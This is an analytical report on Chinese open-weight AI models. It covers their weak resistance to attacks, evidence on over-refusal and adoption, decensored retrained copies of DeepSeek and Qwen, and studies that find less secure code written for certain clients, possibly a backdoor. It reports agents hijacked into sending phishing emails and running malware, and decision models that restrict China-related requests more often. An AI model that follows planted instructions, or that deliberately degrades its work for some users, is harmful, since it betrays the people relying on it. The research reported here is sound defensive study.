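A low refusal rate might also reflect weak safeguards. When CAISI applied a common attack technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

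These results don't explain DeepSeek's permissiveness on ordinary requests. CAISI measured how well the safeguards resist attacks, while SpeechMap and the Oversight Board made direct requests. When the board's researchers asked for arguments justifying violence against officials, or for verses depicting it, both DeepSeek models refused more than 97 percent of the time. Grok 4 Fast refused 73 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 72 percent. DeepSeek's models evidently have safeguards, but attacks easily bypass them.

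This limits the advantage the defenders can claim. A novelist who runs a model on a laptop gains from fewer refusals and loses little from poor resistance to attack. A company that lets a model read customers' emails and act on them has much more to lose, and may prefer a model that sometimes refuses needlessly but resists attacks better.

### Whether over-caution is driving users away

The claim also has a commercial half, that over-cautious Western companies are losing users to Chinese models. Chinese models are certainly popular, and Qwen has a huge lead in downloads, though sources differ on the period its 3 billion downloads cover. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) says Qwen reached that figure in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes it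 as a cumulative total across all platforms. It attributes about 2 billion of the downloads to Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million there for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

Download counts don't show why developers chose a model, and the usual explanations have little to do with refusals. A November investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes American adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) cites affordability and efficiency.

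ChinaFile found more users who were indifferent to political censorship than users who had left Western models because they were too cautious. "I would just like some computer plz," one wrote on a DeepSeek forum. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told the magazine that businesses mostly need models to answer questions such as where a customer's order is. People on Reddit complain that OpenAI's chatbots won't recite song lyrics or summarise dark novels, but this is poor evidence that they have switched to Qwen.

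Estimates of how many US businesses use Chinese models vary widely. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z said that 80 percent of the start-ups approaching it used a Chinese open model. Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that 0.1 percent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Both can be true, because a start-up that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing and would not appear in subscription data. Some of Ramp's customers tried DeepSeek and then switched to inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is the opposite of the shift the claim describes.

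Chinese models also lose some customers because of political worries. Lambert reported in Interconnects in 2025 that many Western companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own hardware, where no data would reach China. The companies feared the indirect influence of Chinese values on their systems and hidden security holes in the code that the models write, and without the training data no developer could fully reassure them. Lambert admitted that this was hearsay, and he has an interest in the claim because he is building an American alternative. But if it is right, many of the companies that avoid these models have never measured how often they refuse requests, because they rule the models out on origin alone.

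## Whether the censorship can be removed from the weights

Users of a closed model have to accept whatever political censorship its developer trained into it. With open weights, other people can retrain the model and publish the result. A decensored version is a copy altered to answer political questions that the original refused or gave distorted answers to. If such versions are cheap to make and work thoroughly, political censorship is a defect of the original release that one team can repair for everybody. Defenders of Chinese models could then concede most of the critics' evidence without losing the argument, but they couldn't do so if the repair were only partial or failed in another language.

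### Two retrained copies of DeepSeek-R1

The American AI search company Perplexity made the best-known early attempt with R1 1776, published in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. According to Perplexity's launch post, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company used the list to build a classifier that recognises prompts on those topics in many languages. It then used the classifier to search questions from users who had agreed to let it train on their data, and found about 40,000 prompts.

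Good answers were harder to collect. R1 tended to skip its written reasoning on sensitive topics, so each training example needed both a factual answer and sound reasoning leading to it. Perplexity described collecting these examples as one of its greatest challenges. It then post-trained R1 on them.

*R1 1776*, the Hugging Face page for Perplexity's model, describes two checks. Human annotators and AI judges rated the model's answers to more than 1,000 multilingual examples for evasion and for "overly sanitized" content, a category broad enough to include some narrative endorsement. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which the model did about as well as the original. However, the company chose both the training topics and the test, so a subject its experts overlooked could easily be missing from both.

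Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. The company trained R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported bias, and on another 110,000 meant to make the model safer. Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 answered nearly all prompts on blocked topics, about as many as R1 1776, and produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1.

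Outside tests by xlr8harder, the developer behind SpeechMap, were less favorable. They found that R1 1776 still refused many requests in Chinese for criticism of governments. SpeechMap's tests also found that neither R1 1776 nor Microsoft's version differed much from the original model on US political speech. That is reassuring about Microsoft's safety training, which might have made the model refuse more requests in general. It also means that a developer who wants fewer refusals on American controversies gains little from either version.

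xlr8harder suspected that the model refused requests in Chinese because it had learned to answer sensitive questions in one language and had not generalised this to another. Political text in Chinese is also more heavily censored to begin with, which would make the model more likely to revert to official answers. However, an AI model had translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

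Censorship itself also generalises imperfectly across languages. SpeechMap tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in May 2025, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarises the results. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish, presumably because few people at Alibaba were checking the Finnish responses. A decensored version needs testing in every language its users speak, and tests in Chinese are the most likely to reveal any remaining censorship.

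### Refusals that return in a compressed model

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that a fixed test might miss. Their program gets a model to name subjects it treats as off limits, asks it for help with each one, and uses the subjects it finds to search for more. A subject counts as refused if the model declines at least half the requests about it. They tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of R1 and R1 1776, which are based on Meta's Llama, rather than the full 671-billion-parameter models.

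DeepSeek's 70B model refused to discuss a wide range of topics that are sensitive for the party. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Naseh and colleagues, who found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's smaller models. The results may differ partly because they used a fixed set of English prompts, whereas the search program keeps following up on whatever produces a refusal.

The refusals showed the same skipped reasoning that Naseh and colleagues had seen in R1. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression. In a balanced sample of 300 responses, 96 percent of refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60 percent of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the party's position.

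The researchers then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. This made an answer beginning with "Sorry" more likely, but the model refused only three questions, one of them about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning therefore accompanies censorship more than it causes it, and making the model reason every time would probably not be enough to remove the censorship.

Whether R1 1776 refused to answer depended on how many bits the researchers used to store each parameter. Quantisation reduces that number, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. A 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits, so people with modest hardware often run quantised copies. R1 1776 refused none of the ten groups of topics that the team compared at 16 bits, but refused all ten at 8 bits. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model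 described the protests, while the 8-bit model immediately ended its reasoning and said it could not answer.

Retraining often changes each parameter only slightly, and rounding may erase some of those changes, though the team did not establish that this was the cause. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the quantised model, which censored much more than the version the company had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, but for about two months some customers who paid for the decensored model may have received a fairly censored one.

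### Whether the facts are still there

How much of the censorship can be removed depends on what information the original model's weights contain. If its developer had filtered every account of the Tiananmen killings out of the training data, retraining would have to teach the history from scratch. If the weights contain the facts but the model has learned not to state them, a much smaller change might be enough.

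*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* examined this in Qwen3-32B. The researchers picked 90 questions that the model often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly, from a larger set on topics including Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward. The correct answers are the most important evidence because a model can't reliably produce specific facts it never learned. Qwen could also classify its own answers as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model could.

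Several general techniques made the answers more truthful. Two of the best were showing the model examples of truthful answers before the question and training it on material that encourages honesty in general. Neither required teaching the model about censored topics such as the history of Xinjiang. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse was less effective, as expected when the problem is false answers. It could also weaken refusals of dangerous requests, which a fix for political censorship should preserve.

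The researchers left out questions that always ended in refusal, so Qwen probably had the knowledge needed to answer the rest. The study therefore provides little evidence about obscure events that Qwen never describes correctly. An uncensored model also supplied the reference facts, so the answer key contains any mistakes that model made.

Example-based prompting also worked on three larger Chinese models that had scored below 30 percent for honesty without it. One was DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later release of the model that Perplexity and Microsoft had already retrained. Their retraining did not carry over to the new release, so someone would have had to repeat it.

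### Decensored Qwen models in 2026

By 2026 several companies were offering decensored models as products or demonstrations. Multiverse Computing (2026) altered Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and measured the effect with an internal benchmark. In October and November, Interpretic AI, the security company Hirundo, and the open-model publisher Nous Research released more detailed figures.

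Interpretic's edit of Qwen3.8-27B cut the number of censored answers to Pan and Xu's sensitive questions from 98 to 4. Hirundo tested two Qwen models on its own set of 500 questions, counting censorship, bias and propaganda. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a retrained copy of Qwen3.8-27B. Its test uses 803 prompts based on English-language laws, news and research reports, and measures how often an answer adopts the Chinese state's account.

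| Original model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic) | 113 questions in Chinese | 87% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Arete-27B) | 803 prompts from English-language sources | 22% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Hirundo) | 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (Hirundo) | 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

These reductions are large, and since three teams got similar results, the reductions are unlikely to all be artefacts of one bad test. But the "before" figures can't be compared with one another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 87 percent on one test and 22 percent on another because the questions, the language and the definition of failure all differed.

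Each company designed or chose the test, ran it, and publishes the altered model that did well on it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has released neither a paper nor code. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Hirundo says it used "behavioral unlearning", extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its abilities. After quoting Hirundo's results in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for more details on how the company had removed the bias.

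The Arete result is the easiest to check, because Nous Research has published the weights, the training data and the whole test. For each prompt, the team took two to four required facts from a dated source. An AI judge, xAI's Grok 4.7, recorded whether each answer stated, missed or contradicted these facts. It had to quote a phrase before marking anything as propaganda. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the test.

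Arete, the decensored Qwen, scored an average of 2.98 out of 5 for facts, up from 2.32 for the original. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a Western model of similar size, scored 2.58. Arete repeated Beijing's line in 0.9 percent of its answers, or about seven out of 803, compared with 0.5 percent for Gemma. On this test at least, that was close to the rate for Western models. Arete's answers were still far from complete, however, and Inkling, the model that Nous used as its teacher, scored 3.96 for facts.

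Arete also shows how easily removing one government's line can turn into adding another point of view. Nous says it trained the model "to reinforce Western values", and its test categories include free markets and the environment as well as freedom of expression. The propaganda score counts only the Chinese state's account, so a model that recited Washington's official positions would get a perfect mark, and the score can't be used to judge whether answers about trade policy are neutral.

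### Code that varies with the client

Some researchers suspect that political training also affects a model's work on tasks unrelated to politics. If so, a decensored version could pass every test about Tiananmen and still have some of these effects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported early signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19 percent otherwise.

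The consultancy Booz Allen then tested four Chinese coding models and one American one. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more vulnerabilities when the user appeared to work for the US government. The worst, Qwen3-Coder, produced 130 percent more. The American model did not behave this way, but a single model is a weak basis for comparison.

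Hirundo's experiment was stricter because it counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company ran Qwen3-Coder itself and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the client changed. The model built 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral ones.

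At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the apps written for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. Hirundo's headline reports the relative difference, that the American client's code was "19% more likely" to be hackable. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral clients. In a smaller set of apps, adding a security instruction to the prompt did not close the gap between the US contractor, with 74 percent of its apps exploitable, and neutral clients, with 59 percent.

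Hirundo says in its appendix that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Its data therefore don't support the word "backdoor", which implies design, though Luria calls earlier findings of this kind "early evidence of backdoors". Small models write a lot of insecure code for all clients. Associations in the training data could also produce the pattern, for example if text about American defence contractors tends to appear near text about hacking. The result may not hold for ordinary clients with routine requests, because Hirundo deliberately picked extreme clients and tested one model on one task, which it chose because the gap had looked clearest there in a small trial of 11 tasks.

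After Hirundo altered the model, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant, and the model built working apps on ten other tasks about as often as before. Hirundo takes this as proof that the party's influence on the weights caused the gaps. It is decent evidence, but it would help to test whether the same amount of retraining on unrelated material also closes the gaps. The repair was also less complete than the announcement suggests, since another comparison in the appendix found that the altered model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client.

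### Products built on the original weights

A decensored version helps only people who use it, and many companies build on the original Qwen weights without looking for one. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of decision models, small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. Many of the popular ones come from Qwen. Hirundo gave the models 496 matched pairs of requests, one about China and one about somewhere else, and compared how strongly each model favoured restricting the two.

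One of the affected models came from Perplexity, which also made R1 1776. On a 100-point scale, the Perplexity model rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than comparable requests about other places. A model from the internet company Cloudflare showed nearly the same gap. An OpenAI decision model showed almost no gap, while Google's showed one of 5.1 points. Someone using a product that contains one of the affected models might have a request about China refused without learning that Qwen was involved.

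Hirundo released patches for 17 such models at the end of November 2026. The patches reduced the gap by 46 to 82 percent, which would leave a gap of 3 to 9 points for Perplexity's model. Thirteen of the patched models fell to Google's level or below, with little loss of accuracy. The repair is less complete than the one Hirundo reported for its Qwen chat and coding models, and it reaches users only if the companies that run the products install it.
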